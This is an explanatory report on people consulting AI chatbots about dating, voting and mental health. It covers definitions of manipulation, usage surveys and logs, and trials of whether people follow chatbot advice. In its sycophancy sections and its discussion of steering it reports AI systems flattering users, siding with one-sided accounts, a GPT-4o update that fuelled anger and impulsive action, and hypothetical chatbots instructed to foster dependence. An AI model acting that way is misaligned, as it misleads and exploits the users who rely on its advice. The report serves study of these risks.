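# AI chatbots as advisers on dating, voting and mental health, and the risk of manipulation

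## What counts as manipulation when a chatbot gives personal advice

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. People use the best-known general-purpose chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, to write code, summarise documents and draft letters, and they also ask them private questions. One person might write, "My boyfriend has barely spoken to me for two weeks. Should I end it?" Another might paste in a ballot and add, "I care about rent and schools. Who should I vote for?" A third might write, "I've hardly slept all week and my chest goes tight when I open my email. What do I do?"

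People who ask a chatbot about dating, voting or mental health get a single fluent answer within seconds, where a web search would return a list of pages to compare. They also disclose things they might keep from a colleague, such as a relationship in trouble, a political leaning or a state of mind. Their questions have no agreed right answer. A party's position on rent control is on record, and a doctor may find a cause for a tight chest, but how much rent should weigh against schools, or a partner's two weeks of silence against three good years together, depends on the person asking. Because the user has little to check the advice against, it matters a great deal how the chatbot arrives at it.

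### How a chatbot produces an answer

Every such chatbot uses a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each word or fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how companies build these models. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal connections when its predictions are wrong. The resulting model can continue almost any text, such as an advice column or an abusive letter, but has no consistent style. In post-training, developers give it one by supplying good answers to imitate, then having people rate its replies and using further training to reward the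 kind they prefer. Much of the calm, sympathetic tone of chatbot advice comes from this stage, and so does some sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support.

The company that runs a chatbot product (the operator) usually places a system prompt before the conversation. This is a set of instructions, normally hidden from the user, that sets the chatbot's role, tone and limits. With different system prompts, the same model can be a homework tutor in one app and a flirtatious companion in another. Many products also have a memory, which stores notes from earlier chats and adds them to the text the model processes. When the user asks about her boyfriend, the model has the operator's instructions, perhaps a stored note that she moved city for him last spring, and her account of the past two weeks, but not his.

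### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion broadly as any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does, including both rational persuasion and manipulation. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation, and coercion and nudging as separate from manipulation. The invented examples below concern the user with the silent boyfriend.

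| Form of influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers relevant facts and sound reasons, with the aim in the open, so that the person can weigh them | "You wrote that he went quiet the week his father fell ill. You could ask him about that first." |
| Manipulation | Gets round or weakens the person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information | "If you don't leave tonight you never will, and you'll have only yourself to blame." |
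| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | A made-up study in which two weeks of silence nearly always meant an affair |
| Coercion | Forcibly restricts the person's options | A threat to publish her messages unless she keeps her subscription |
| Nudging | Changes how the options appear and leaves them all available | "Talk to him" at the top of the list, "end it" at the bottom |

To count manipulation, the team looks for eight manipulative cues, or recognisable tactics, in a chatbot's replies: appealing to guilt, appealing to fear, maligning other people, making users doubt their surroundings, making users doubt their own perception, making false promises, pressuring users to conform, and creating false urgency or scarcity.

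The definitions come from an earlier framework by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. A chatbot can mix the two just as easily in one reply.

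Philosophers have not settled what counts as manipulation either. Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), sorts most theories into three families. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Read literally, this excludes guilt trips and nagging, because the target notices them and thinks about them, but a looser reading is broad enough to include dressing up for a date. The second family defines manipulation as trickery, which covers Iago's lies to Othello but not nagging. The third defines it as pressure, which covers nagging but not lies. Noggle proposes that every form of manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. Whether pressure works this way is still disputed.

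The sharpest disagreement about chatbots is over whether manipulation has to be hidden. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. On their view, an open guilt trip is probably a failed attempt at manipulation, because someone who notices the tactic can allow for it. The DeepMind team would count the same guilt trip as a manipulative cue whether or not the user noticed the tactic. Both positions have merit, but concealment is unusually easy with chatbots, because a user can read every word of a reply and still not know that the chatbot was following an instruction in its system prompt to favour one answer.

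Nudges are harder to classify. Susser and colleagues accept nutrition labels because they help people reflect, but are suspicious of cafeterias that put salad at eye level, because this works best on people who do not notice it. A chatbot has to list options in some order, and defenders of nudging have argued that an unavoidable influence cannot be manipulative. Noggle replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

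### Process harm and outcome harm

Influence can harm people through its method or its result. Akbulut and colleagues call it process harm when manipulation undermines someone's ability to deliberate, which they say happens even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm is a change of belief or behaviour that goes against the person's own interest.

Manipulation and harm can each occur without the other. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an AI system that uses good arguments to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet, after which the person develops an eating disorder, even though nothing was wrong with the method. In a reverse case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The result is good, but it would have been better if the friend had found an honest way to help. Many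 philosophers therefore regard manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it.

Sarah Buss rejects the usual explanation of why manipulation is wrong, which is that it destroys autonomy. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that courtship involves a good deal of benign manipulation. Her critics reply that false information makes people less able to achieve their chosen goals. This reply seems especially strong when applied to advice, because people ask for advice to make better choices.

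The DeepMind team uses propensity, how often a model uses manipulative cues, as a proxy for process harm, and efficacy, how much people's beliefs or actions change after talking to the model, as a proxy for outcome harm. Efficacy is a loose proxy, because a good argument also changes minds. The team tested public policy, finance and health, and left mental health, companionship and romance to future work, so the ballot question is the opening request closest to what it tested.

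A surprising decision is weak evidence of manipulation. The writer Sarah Skwire made this point in criticizing two economists who, in her view, saw manipulation wherever poorer consumers made choices the economists would not have made. If the first user leaves her boyfriend after an hour with a chatbot, we can't tell from the break-up alone how the chatbot influenced her.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

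Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intention. A chatbot may have no intentions in the ordinary sense, so on a strict reading it could never manipulate anyone, however its replies affected people.

Even between people, manipulation may not require an intention to manipulate. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want one's way and be reckless about how one gets it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan never consciously intended this. If Joan is manipulating her relatives, then manipulation does not require conscious intention.

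Whether manipulation requires intent matters in practice for AI systems, because they can behave manipulatively without anyone planning it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons. Models imitate human writing, some of which is manipulative, and training that rewards approval, clicks or viewing time will reward manipulation if it raises the score. The paper proposes a less demanding definition of intent, under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves an objective. This definition distinguishes a stray guilt-inducing sentence from a systematic pattern without making any claim about consciousness. Researchers disagree about how to show that a system is planning in this sense, but the paper argues that designers remain responsible in any case.

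Another approach is to look for intention outside the chatbot. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists four possible sources: the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims, and the foreseeable effects. Relying on foreseeable effects resembles the legal idea of negligence. The philosopher Michael Klenk similarly defines manipulation as careless influence, exerted without regard to whether it gives the target good reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues leave intention out of their definition. They count a reply as manipulative if it exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making.

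For personal advice, the standards based on carelessness and likely effect are easier to apply than those based on intent. Outsiders can examine a chatbot's replies and ask what its developer tested for, but they can seldom establish intent. The easier standards also cover more cases. The El-Sayed definition includes misrepresenting information, so a plain mistake about a candidate's record can come close to counting as manipulation. The 2026 DeepMind paper is not quite consistent about intent. Its definition requires that the influence be deliberate, but its measure counts cues in the text without testing whether anyone intended them.

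### Four routes of influence

A chatbot can shift a user by four routes, and the question about the silent boyfriend can go wrong by any of them.

A chatbot can give wrong or biased advice without any motive. Its reply may include an invented statistic about couples who stop talking, or it may reflect training text in which silence means rejection, when in the user's family silence means worry. Better information would correct the advice in either case.

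A user who writes "barely spoken to me" and "should I end it?" is already leaning towards an answer, and a sycophantic reply repeats that answer in more confident and better organised prose. She may take the reply for a second opinion, though much of it is her own view. Improving factual accuracy helps less here, since every fact in the reply may already be true.

Steering comes from whoever controls the chatbot, through its system prompt or training. A dating app gains a customer if the user becomes single, and a companion app, sold as a friend or romantic partner, gains if the user spends evenings talking to it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes of feeling alone. A chatbot with the hidden aim of increasing dependence might offer to be "the one place you come to", while one with a supportive aim would give advice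 that leaves the user's independence intact. The user sees only one reply and has nothing to compare it with.

Reliance on a chatbot builds up over weeks, and each reply may be unobjectionable. For example, a woman might ask the chatbot to word every message to a man she is dating, ask it what his replies mean, and stop phoning her sister. According to Bengio and colleagues, several studies have found that products optimised for engagement, including some companion apps, can foster psychological dependence.

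Secretly steering a user towards the operator's interest by exploiting a weakness such as loneliness is manipulation under nearly any definition. Agreeing with users or making them reliant on the chatbot counts more readily if the definition requires only carelessness. An honest error usually does not count, though it can do as much damage. These behaviours overlap in real conversations. For example, an operator who wants long chats may get them by making the chatbot agreeable.

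### How to read the numbers

In a randomised trial, researchers might recruit 1,000 people in unhappy relationships and assign them by lottery either to consult a chatbot or to read a leaflet. Because chance forms the groups, a difference between them too large to be luck comes from the chatbot rather than from the sort of person who likes using one.

Suppose 20% of the leaflet group and 25% of the chatbot group break up within three months. The difference is 5 percentage points, but the same difference sounds larger when reported as a 25% relative increase.

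An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, where the odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. In the chatbot group the odds of a break-up are 25 to 75, or 0.33, and in the leaflet group they are 20 to 80, or 0.25, so the odds ratio is 1.33. A value of 1.0 means no difference between the groups. An odds ratio of 2 corresponds to a rise from 50% to 67%, or from 2% to about 4%, so it roughly doubles the number of people only when the starting share is small. Akbulut and colleagues compared chatbots with cards of one-sided arguments, so 1.0 in their results means that the chatbot moved people as much as the cards did, which may be a fair amount.

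Researchers often express differences in scale scores in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary. If well-being scores have an SD of 20 points and the chatbot group ends 4 points higher than the leaflet group, the effect is 0.2 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user scores higher than about 58% of the leaflet group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

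## How many people ask chatbots for personal advice, and whether they follow it

A chatbot can affect a break-up or a vote only if people ask it for advice and then act on the answer. To measure how much people ask, researchers survey them about their habits or count topics in samples of real conversations. The two methods can give very different figures without either being wrong, because the first counts people and the second counts conversations. In October 2026, 8% of American adults told pollsters that they were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. In a sample that Anthropic described the same month, about one in 200 US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

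### What people report in surveys

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of them use chatbots and about a quarter do so every day. The most common purpose is looking up information, which about four in ten adults use chatbots for. One in ten adults, or roughly a fifth of chatbot users, use them for emotional support.

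The figures below, from Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, differ widely by age. Each is a percentage of all US adults in that age group, including those who never use a chatbot.

| Purpose | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Companionship | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

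Americans under 30 are about two and a half times as likely as those over 65 to ask a chatbot for medical advice. This roughly matches the difference in overall use, since only about a quarter of over-65s use chatbots at all, compared with six in ten or more of under-50s. Under-30s are ten times as likely as over-65s to use a chatbot for emotional support, and their heavier overall use explains only part of that gap. Pew interviewed only adults for these figures, but its earlier research found that looking up information was a top use for teenagers as well.

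The figure was much higher in a poll by Elon University and The Washington Post. According to Newsday, 27% of American adults bring personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots, as do almost 40% of those under 50. The category includes relationship advice, romantic chat and company when alone, but also entertainment, which probably explains much of the gap with Pew's 10%.

In May 2026, YouGov interviewed more than 4,000 adults and drew from them a representative group of 1,000 who regularly used AI for personal advice. Nearly 60% of this group called chatbots very or moderately helpful for making personal decisions. Nearly four in ten had told AI things they would not tell other people, and nearly a third considered the chatbot they used most to be a friend. But more than a third thought chatbots agreed with them too much, and 15% said chatbots made them feel less in touch with reality.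 The favourable answers probably overstate how helpful chatbots are to everyone who tries them, because people who found one useless for a personal problem are unlikely to have become regular users.

*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes a survey of 2,028 people in the UIK, of whom 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Most of them did so less than once a week, with 8% of the sample reporting weekly use and 4% daily use.

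None of these surveys measures dating advice separately. The closest figure comes from Enock and Margetts (2026), who surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Among people who use chatbots at least weekly, 31% said they used them for personal and emotional support, for which the survey gave the examples "talking through relationship problems, or asking for help with important decisions". The share of all adults must be lower, and the sample leaned towards people at ease with technology, with 59% holding a university degree and 89% rating their digital skills as good or very good.

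Enock and Margetts also found that about 38% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat on personal relationships, compared with 63% to 70% on elections, health, legal matters and other public topics. People seem to be warier of chatbots when the answer depends on someone outside the conversation, such as a boyfriend who has stopped replying.

The best survey on voting is again Pew's. Pew questioned 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, about three weeks before the midterms, and found that 8% were using chatbots for election information, or about one in six chatbot users (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Most of those seeking election information wanted to know about candidates or issues. The share who asked a chatbot to choose for them is presumably smaller, but NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide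 how to vote* (2026) describes voters who ask AI to research their ballot and even to decide whom they should vote for.

### What people ask in real conversations

Companies that run chatbots can count requests without relying on users' memories. Anthropic, for example, samples conversations with Claude, anonymises them, and uses software to label each one by subject and by what Claude produced, such as an explanation or a document. It publishes only totals and leaves out groups so small that users could be identified.

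Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from a single week. In the United States, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Users asked for a recommendation on whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%. That is only about 25 conversations in a sample of 250,000, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that about one in fifty election conversations included such a request.

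Political conversations with chatbots rose steeply as the vote approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations on Election Day were about politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the earlier share. Most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding in obscure contests, such as those for judges and ballot measures. Voters tend to have little other information about those contests, so they have less to weigh against a chatbot's recommendation than they would in a Senate race.

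In 2024, election-related use made up less than 0.5% of activity across all of Anthropic's products, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the vote, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*. These figures are only loosely comparable with those for 2026, because they include use by businesses that connect their own software to the model.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), published in the newsletter Free Systems, found a similar pattern in data that Anthropic had released for April and May 2026. Politics and public records made up about half a percent of US conversations, about the same share as home furnishing, and ranked 66th of 189 topics. Claude gave an explanation in nearly half of these political conversations, an analysis or summary in more than a fifth, and advice or a recommendation in only 3%.

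The newsletter also estimated how much an election raises political use by comparing the change from April to May in eight states that held primaries in May with the change in 22 states that had not yet voted. The primaries raised the political share of use by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. Eight states is a small sample, but only two of the 210 topics checked showed a larger increase, and related subjects such as geopolitics and personal finance showed no similar rise.

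"Politics" made up 0.5% of Claude conversations in one count and 5.75% in another from the same country a few months later. Most of the difference probably comes from how the category was defined. Anthropic's later category includes following the news, academic research on public policy and dealing with government services, while the earlier, narrower one covers politics and public records. A share of conversations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the category contains.

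Personal matters take up more of people's chats than elections do. Newsday, citing OpenAI, reports that 9% of ChatGPT messages in June 2026 fell under "self-expression", more than double the share in August 2024. That category includes casual chat and personal reflection as well as relationship advice, so the share for relationship advice alone is unknown. A closer estimate comes from Anthropic's analysis of 1 million Claude conversations, released in April 2026. About 6% of users wanted personal guidance, mostly about health or careers, and about 12% of that group wanted relationship advice, or roughly 0.7% overall. Newsday describes the 6% as a share of users, but Anthropic sampled conversations, an important difference discussed below.

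### Why surveys and logs differ

Suppose a woman has 500 chats with a chatbot in a year and asks about her ballot in one of them. If a pollster asks whether she has used a chatbot for election information, she says yes, and she counts as much as someone who asked every day. In the company's logs, her question makes up 0.2% of her chats.

The same arithmetic applies to a town of 1,000 adults who match Pew's figures, so that about 500 use chatbots and 80 use them for election information. Suppose each user has 500 chats a year, or 250,000 in total, and each of the 80 asks one election question. A survey would find that 8% of adults use chatbots for election information, while a log of the year's chats would show 80 election chats in 250,000, or 0.03%. If all 80 people asked in the week before the vote, election questions would make up 1.7% of that week's roughly 4,800 chats. The percentages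 differ because the survey counts people while the logs count chats, and because the two logs cover different periods.

Surveys and logs also cover different people. A survey like Pew's represents all adults, but a log represents one company's customers and gives most weight to those who chat most. About 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, but Gottfried and colleagues found that one in ten or fewer use Claude. Claude's users bring it a lot of work, with business operations, homework, promotional writing and starting a business together accounting for more than 18% of US conversations. Personal questions make up a smaller share of such a log than they would for a product that people use mainly in the evening.

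Labelling also causes some requests for personal advice to be missed. A user might spend an hour comparing rental flats with a chatbot and ask near the end whether she should move in with her partner at all. If the software assigns each chat one main subject, it files hers under housing. Survey results, by contrast, depend on how people understand a phrase like "emotional support", whether they remember the occasion, and whether they will admit to it.

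Surveys are better for estimating how many people a bad or biased answer could reach, and logs are better for estimating how many chances a chatbot has to give one. Chatbots have few such chances in politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instructed a chatbot to argue about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the people using it had seen the subject mentioned, even though the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week. By contrast, when someone asks whether to leave her boyfriend, the chatbot doesn't need to find an opening because she has raised the subject herself.

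A topic can matter even if it makes up a small share of conversations. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* notes that Facebook executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw, but this did little to reassure people who thought the company could sway elections. Someone may spend only two minutes in a year asking a chatbot about their ballot, and the answer may still decide how they vote for a judge.

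### Whether people follow the advice

The best evidence on whether people act on a chatbot's advice comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), a randomised trial by the AI Security Institute. The researchers recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Participants filled in questionnaires on their mood and well-being and chose health, careers or relationships as their subject. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024.

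People in eight of the groups discussed a problem in the area they had chosen, and the researchers gave the model a different combination of instructions for each group. They used either a minimal safety prompt or a fuller one that borrowed from psychological therapy, asked for either concrete steps or general advice, and either supplied or withheld the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control, talked with the chatbot about their hobbies and interests.

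About 95% of the participants returned two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed any advice from the conversation. In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group.

The chatbot also gave the hobby group suggestions, about 0.4 per exchange, although nobody had told it to advise them. If six in ten people act on tips about a hobby, much of the 75.6% may reflect people's willingness to try something small, or to tell a researcher that they did. The 16-point difference between the groups is a better measure of what is specific to asking a chatbot for personal advice.

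People did not become much more cautious when more was at stake. The researchers used software to rate the stakes of each piece of advice by how consequential it was, how easily the person could reverse it and how much time it would take. Participants followed more than 60% of the advice rated "high" or "very high", which was not reliably different from the rate for trivial advice. The rate varied somewhat with the seriousness of the problem itself, and was highest for moderately serious problems and lowest, at 62%, for the most serious. However, most participants brought fairly low-stakes matters to the chatbot, and the researchers could not ethically assign anyone a grave problem. "High stakes" therefore means high for this sample, and the results are weak evidence of how someone deciding whether to end a marriage would respond to advice.

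Among people whose conversations concerned health, 73.0% followed the advice, compared with 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. Only the difference between health and careers was statistically significant. Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. So were people who found it surprising, which suggests that users don't only take advice they already agree with. However, an exploratory analysis linked flattery by the chatbot to higher rates of following advice. These are all correlations, and the same trait could make a person both more likely to draw flattery from a chatbot and more likely to follow its advice.

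Of the three instructions the researchers varied, only personalisation reliably affected how many people followed the advice. When GPT-4o had the participant's details, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The personalised model gave no more suggestions than the other, so that does not explain the gap. The researchers think knowing the person's situation made the advice more practical. If so, the effect would have little to do with manipulation. A model that could draw on years of someone's chats might have a larger effect than one with a questionnaire.

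### Whether the advice helped

Following the advice did not make people better off than chatting about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined several standard questionnaires into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later they scored 0.02 lower, with a range of uncertainty from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so the groups no longer clearly differed. Personalised advice led to slightly better well-being at follow-up than unpersonalised advice, but no better than chatting about hobbies.

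Participants who followed the advice reported larger improvements in well-being than those who ignored it. The same was true of the hobby group, where the pattern was if anything stronger. People ready to change something in their lives may both follow suggestions and feel better, whatever the suggestions are.

Averages can hide people who got worse, so the researchers also checked how many participants crossed the standard screening threshold for depression or anxiety or showed clearly worse symptoms. Between 6% and 8% of each group did, with similar rates among people who had discussed a problem and those who had discussed a pastime. This is somewhat reassuring about a single conversation, but a trial of this size could miss a rare severe reaction.

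The advice was mostly sound. The researchers trained a second model on examples graded by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors. This model checked every reply before the participant saw it and had GPT-4o rewrite any that seemed harmful. On later review, 0.09% of the replies were potentially harmful, and without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. Ordinary chatbots may not have such a filter, so the trial tested a somewhat safer chatbot than the ones people use at home.

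The trial's design limits what we can conclude from the 75% figure. Nobody checked whether participants had done what they reported, and people paid to receive advice may feel that they ought to have used it. The researchers supplied the setting and the chatbot's instructions, and they told participants to treat the advice with caution. They tested one model, now more than two years old, in one country and for 20 minutes. No comparison group took the same problems to a friend, a counsellor or a leaflet, so we cannot tell from the trial whether people follow a chatbot's advice more readily than advice from other sources.

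Most importantly for manipulation, no group received deliberately bad advice. People who follow sensible advice three times out of four might follow harmful advice just as often, or they might notice that something was wrong. A little evidence suggests they would notice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) varied the quality of the reasons an AI system gave for its moral advice, and people seldom adopted advice that came with bad reasons. That protects users against poor arguments, but less against a well-argued reply that relies on a false fact or leaves out a boyfriend's side of the story.

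### What changes over repeated conversations

A single session cannot show how people respond to a chatbot that they consult daily and that remembers them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial at Google DeepMind, reported in *Tailored to you*. They paid participants to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five consecutive days, and analysed data from the 992 who finished. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or how people show affection.

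The researchers randomly assigned participants to three versions of the chatbot. One kept no memory of previous days. A memory version received a growing summary of earlier conversations. A survey version received a profile that another model had written from a long questionnaire on the participant's personality, habits and life events. In a two-day pilot, the researchers saw the chatbot making some conversations more emotional, so they changed the instructions for all three versions to prevent this.

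Repeated use had more effect than personalisation. Over five days of talking about their relationships, participants felt closer to the chatbot by 0.15 points a day, around an average of about 4.2, and came to see it as more competent and more useful. These changes did not differ significantly between the three versions. Participants became somewhat attached even to a chatbot that kept no memory of previous days.

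The results on advice partly conflict with those of the UK trial. After the first session, people with either personalised version were less willing to take its advice than people with the plain one, by 0.34 points for the memory version and 0.39 for the survey version. Willingness then rose in every group. It rose fastest with the survey version, whose gap with the plain version had narrowed by about half by the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people at first resent a stranger who seems to know about them. That explanation fits the survey version better than the memory version, which had no information about users to recall on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that the wording of the instructions for personalising replies may also have put people off.

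The two trials also measured different things. The UK researchers asked people weeks later what they had done, while the DeepMind team asked them each day how receptive they were to the advice. Someone can dislike a personal remark and still find two weeks later that the suggestion suited her life. Across the two trials, the effect of personalisation was modest and had no consistent direction, which is less than many warnings about personalised persuasion imply.

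The DeepMind team also tested whether personalisation made people less critical. After the last session, participants listed alternative uses for a household object, with suggestions from the AI, some of which were impossible. They believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. Those with the memory version accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones, by 0.17 SD, but the team had not planned this comparison and did not correct for the number of tests it ran.

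Memory may also lead people to reveal more. The number of personal details in the transcripts rose in all groups, and fastest in the group using the version with memory. Participants in that group did not rate their conversations as more intimate than the others did, so by the later sessions they may have been telling the chatbot more than they realised. The average difference was small, 3.34 details against 3.04, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

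Before and after the five days, participants rated how comfortable they would feel asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend and an expert for advice. At the end they were most comfortable with the chatbot. The most troubling result is that comfort with asking people fell in the groups that used the plain and memory versions, while comfort with asking friends and experts held steady in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues tentatively suggest that a chatbot that picks up yesterday's conversation feels more like a person than one that recites a file of facts, and so more easily takes a person's place.

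A shift like this could, over months, lead a user to stop phoning her sister, but the trial cannot establish that it does. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether people's comfort with asking friends would have fallen anyway after a week of answering questions about their relationships. The researchers also measured what people said they would feel comfortable doing on the last day of the study, and did not follow up to see whom they asked the next time they had a problem.

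## Dating and relationship advice and the effect of a chatbot that agrees

In DeepMind's five-day trial, the researchers chose each day's topic. When people choose for themselves, they often bring chatbots smaller, more practical romantic problems. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), the most common use is drafting messages to potential matches and interpreting the replies. Daters also ask for help with a profile, an opening line or a polite goodbye.

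People who receive such messages disagree about them. A 27-year-old business owner told the reporter that she would much rather get an AI-written farewell than hear nothing, while a 22-year-old student would not reply to anyone she knew was sending her AI-written messages. A few interviews cannot show how common either reaction is, or how couples who begin this way get on later. In ABC News' *AI chatbots are helping people talk with dating partners* (2026), Logan Ury of the dating app Hinge argues for restraint on the practical ground that the person who turns up for the date should be the one the match has been talking to.

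A chatbot can suggest an opening line without knowing who is right, but decoding a message or judging a quarrel depends on that, and the chatbot has only one person's account. If a user writes that her boyfriend snapped at her for no reason, it can ask her questions but cannot get his side. A friend who knows them both might remember how she spoke to him at dinner, and a couples counsellor would ask to see him. Liesel Sharabi, who runs a laboratory on relationships and technology at Arizona State University, advises users to describe both sides as fully as they can, but does not think this solves the problem.

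Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic used a Claude model to grade whether Claude pushed back, held its position under challenge and kept its praise in proportion. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed outright that the absent person was in the wrong. In others, it helped users, at their request, read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. The grader could misjudge a chat, so the contrast between topics is probably more reliable than either percentage.

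Anthropic suggests that Claude is more sycophantic in relationship conversations because users give one-sided accounts and argue back more often. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback has the same effect on every topic, the additional pushback would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a percentage point. Most of the gap would then have to come from something else, plausibly from Claude hearing only one partner's account.

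### How training makes a chatbot agreeable

A chatbot can become agreeable without anyone wanting it to. In the rating stage of post-training, a person sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will pick. The reward model gives each reply a score, *r*, and a standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

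P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Suppose a chatbot tells a user in reply A that she was right to be angry, and suggests in reply B that she may have misread her boyfriend. If raters pick A 55% of the time, the reward model will learn to score A about 0.2 higher than B, because σ(0.2) is about 0.55.

Developers next train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training. It multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly the training favours high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, the raters' slight lean towards agreement multiplies the odds of the agreeing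 reply by e^(0.2β). A chatbot that began by agreeing half the time would agree 73% of the time at β = 5 and 88% of the time at β = 10.

The effect is weaker when the model starts with a firm answer. With the same scores and β = 10, a chatbot that at first agreed only 1% of the time would end up agreeing about 7%. Facts are probably somewhat protected, since a model's training text gives the correct capital of France many thousands of times. The model has no such settled answer about whether a particular boyfriend was being unfair.

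Training can also make a chatbot less agreeable, if raters prefer to see mistakes corrected. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, the reward models scored agreement higher on average than correction. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidate replies grew, agreement rose on the prompts where it scored higher than correction and fell on the others, which were the majority. But when a user asks about a quarrel with a partner, the rater has no fact to check, and the more supportive reply may more easily get the higher rating.

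The researchers also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message rates the replies. They did not test this, but a chatbot's thumbs-up button collects ratings in this way. A user who has just complained about her boyfriend, for example, is unlikely to judge a reply about him neutrally.

OpenAI had trouble with this kind of feedback in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made several changes, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release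 test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

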